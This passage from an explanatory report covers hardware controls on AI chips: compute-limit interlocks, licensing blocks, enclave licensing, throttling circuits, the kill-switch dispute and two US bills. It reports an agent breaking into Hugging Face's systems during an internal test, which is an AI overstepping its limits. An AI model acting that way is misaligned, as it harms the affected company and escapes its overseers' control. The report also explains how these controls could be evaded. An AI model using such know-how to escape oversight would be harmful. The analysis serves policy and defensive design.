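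The easiest way for a developer to cheat is to train up to the limit, save the half-finished model, restart the machines with their counters at zero and load the model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. In the first, an auditor would inspect incoming data and publish its fingerprint, and the interlock would admit only data with a matching fingerprint. In the second, the interlock would admit data only if its fingerprint had been public for some time, such as three months. With a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 operations under a limit of 10^26 takes ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.

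The scheme assumes that each interlock can count its accelerator's operations from the chip's internal counters, instructions or power use, but an attacker might falsify any of these. It may also miss work that never leaves the machine, such as thousands of failed attempts at writing a good training example when the developer keeps only the successful one.

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to training very large models and has almost no bearing on how people use them. A model with 32 billion parameters does roughly 64 billion operations for each token, so a 300-token email takes about 2 × 10^13 operations. An agent using this model could write about five trillion such emails before it reached the threshold.

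Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing data centres. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the chip designers. The tamper-evident enclosure is among the smaller jobs, at 2 to 10 person-years, while the processor design would take 10 to 40. They aimed to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027.

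### Licences and permission from the owner

An off-switch enforces the simpler rule that a chip may run only while somebody authorises it. Anyone hiding a stolen chip can shield it from radio signals and keep it offline, so an "off" command might never arrive. Petrie's design therefore stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Each of the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design keeps its own allowance, which works as follows:

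1. When the chip starts, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and raises the allowance.
4. Every operation the block permits lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

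That part is small but essential, such as adding two numbers or sending data left or right, so cutting out a block would make the chip give wrong answers. An attacker has to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them, whereas an attack on a computer normally needs to succeed only once. Petrie puts each block at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

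A flaw in the signature method could still defeat all the blocks at once, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December make that risk harder to dismiss. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. This kind stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper could know half of the bits. About 25 of the next 50 would still be secret, and trying every combination at one a second would take about a year.

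That estimate looks optimistic. If the block selects 50 new positions after every wrong guess, some selections will fall mostly on bits the attacker already knows. On average, the attacker has a 75% chance of getting each bit right, and so needs about 1 / 0.75^50, or 1.8 million, attempts, which takes about three weeks at one attempt a second. The builder could fix this by storing more bits or requiring more of them in each licence.

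Licences can also force owners to install updates, which NVIDIA's mining limiter could not do. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence should specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. An owner who refuses an update can then no longer use the chip once the current licence expires. With three-month licences, the owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten that delay but leave less time to restore a broken connection to the authoriser.

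Nobody has built a chip with these blocks, and Petrie leaves open who should authorise it and on what grounds. The licensing gate in Lee's patent approves a particular agent, whereas Petrie's blocks approve a chip, whatever program it runs. If the hospital's server had a valid licence, the agent could send the spreadsheet. A lapsed licence would stop both the agent and the radiologists' software. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models, but a licensed model could still write a harmful email.

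In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated a related control that needs no new chip. The model ran inside a secure enclave, a kind of TEE, on a machine that didn't belong to the model's owner. The enclave ran each inference only with the owner's permission, so the owner could count the uses and cut them off.

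This proposal is the closest to something a hospital might use, because it works with existing processors and controls a particular model. It would let a vendor install a valuable model on the hospital's server and withdraw it if somebody found a serious flaw. The owner would have to rely on attestation to know that the enclave was genuine, and the hospital would lose its agent whenever it lost contact with the owner. The permission covers the use of the model, not the content of the email it writes. To judge the email, the owner would have to read it, which would mean sending patient records to another outsider.

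### Slowing the model down

Shutting down a chip is drastic when nobody is sure that anything is wrong. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University, proposes circuits that slow a language model while it runs. They reason that a slower AI system does less damage before somebody can investigate, and that switching to a smaller model to regain speed would make the system less capable.

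The four circuits restrict the chip's memory, because an accelerator can't calculate while it waits for data. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The fourth limits access to the small, fast memory inside each core. All four adapt methods that chip designers already use for other purposes, and each adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements.

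The team tested the idea on a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA chip. A language model works in two phases, and the circuits affect them differently. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. The table shows how much performance fell when the team cut each resource to an eighth or made the delay eight times longer.

| What the circuit restricts | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
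|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. To slow both reading and writing, an operator would have to combine circuits, for instance by shrinking the cache and lengthening the delay. These figures come from one typical calculation in each phase, but estimates for three complete models followed the same pattern.

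Ma and Forzani also ran six programs that don't use language models, taken from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The restrictions slowed them far less than they slowed the language model. The main exception was a physics simulation that also relies on the memory inside each core. Turning off some of the cores, however, slowed nearly everything. Being able to slow mainly the language model would matter on a shared server, but the six programs included no other kind of AI. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays often relies on similar matrix calculations, so throttling the hospital's email agent might also delay the radiologists.

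The restrictions take effect quickly. Three of the circuits act on prefill, and the slowest, which shrinks the cache, needs about 80,000 clock cycles to settle. The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but at the chip's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds.

The throttling proposal leaves others to detect when to throttle. The chip could classify the model's behaviour itself, but then it would have to judge content. It could instead obey a signed command from a trusted authority, which would need to guard its key as carefully as the authoriser of an off-switch. An owner with enough chips could also make up for the lost speed, since five chips at a fifth of their speed can do about as much work as one at full speed if the work divides easily.

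Throttling is useful against harms that need a lot of computing, such as an agent searching thousands of systems for a way in. It does little against a single act. If the clerk's email normally took six seconds to write, cutting the speed by 80% would increase that to about 30 seconds, and the consultant would still receive the spreadsheet.

### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of these mechanisms are mostly worried about the most powerful models. Petrie and Aarne argue that developers and governments may soon need to make credible promises about what they are training. Within one country, a cloud company could report on its customers, but rival countries may have no inspector they both trust to look inside their data centres. Without a way to check, each has reason to suspect the other of cheating. Chips are a practical place for the check because training a leading model takes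 a great many of them, and only a few companies can make them.

NVIDIA's public position in 2025 was that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued this in August, days after Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in one of its chips. He said that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that criminals and hostile governments will eventually find, and that hospitals, banks and other essential services depend on these chips. He compared the idea with the Clipper chip, a US government plan from the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a set of keys for officials. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

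Petrie's own list of attacks supports part of this argument. A thief who stole the authoriser's keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of those keys would permanently disable every chip that relied on them. Petrie proposes dividing control of the keys among several parties, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These steps make a disaster less likely, but a licensed chip could still fail in a way that today's chips can't. A hospital would take on that risk mainly to prevent misuse by other people.

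The objection is weaker against mechanisms that only measure. A guarantee processor that signs a statement about past training can't turn anything off, and in the basic version of flexHEG the owner decides whether to show the statement to anyone. An open design also addresses the complaint about secrecy better than a manufacturer's promise would. To limit abuse by whoever writes the rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest guaranteeing every chip a reduced level of performance that no later update could take away. They acknowledge that nobody could fix a security flaw in that mode without the users' cooperation.

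Reber's distinction between features the owner controls and features imposed from outside is harder to get around, because a control that an owner can switch off is useless against that owner. Reber's principle, accepted in full, therefore rules out using chips to enforce a treaty or stop a smuggler, however well engineers design the mechanism. Anyone who rejects the principle has to show that several parties can hold the keys for years without losing them, leaking them or using them against each other, which no one has tested on AI chips.

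### Two bills before Congress

The argument has reached the US Congress in two bills. As of December 5, 2026, neither is law.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is about location. It aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. As Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains, the options include inspections, statements from companies and "ping-based" signals from the chip. In one common form of ping, a trusted server sends a random number and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a limit on the distance:

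distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so a server in Singapore could rule out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may just be busy. The check also fails if somebody extracts the chip's signing key and uses it in another machine.

The bill may not lead to any new hardware. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, reads this to mean that one of these would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose which. Rehman also objects that "periodic" visits need not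 be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement on exported chips, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement tracking, according to Newsroom America. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account concerns only whether tracking is possible and doesn't contradict NVIDIA's argument against kill switches, because a chip can report its location without anyone being able to turn it off.

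The bill is one of three on chip exports that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected to the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The final text had not yet been released on December 4, so the wording of the location requirement could change.

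Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would regulate AI companies rather than chips. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that failed to keep a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

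According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. The hospital would fall far below both figures, although the company that supplies its model might not. A company that runs its models in its own data centres could presumably comply with ordinary software and a clear chain of command, without any special circuit, but those measures would not affect copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

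The bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The agent was taking part in an internal test and used an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

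In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
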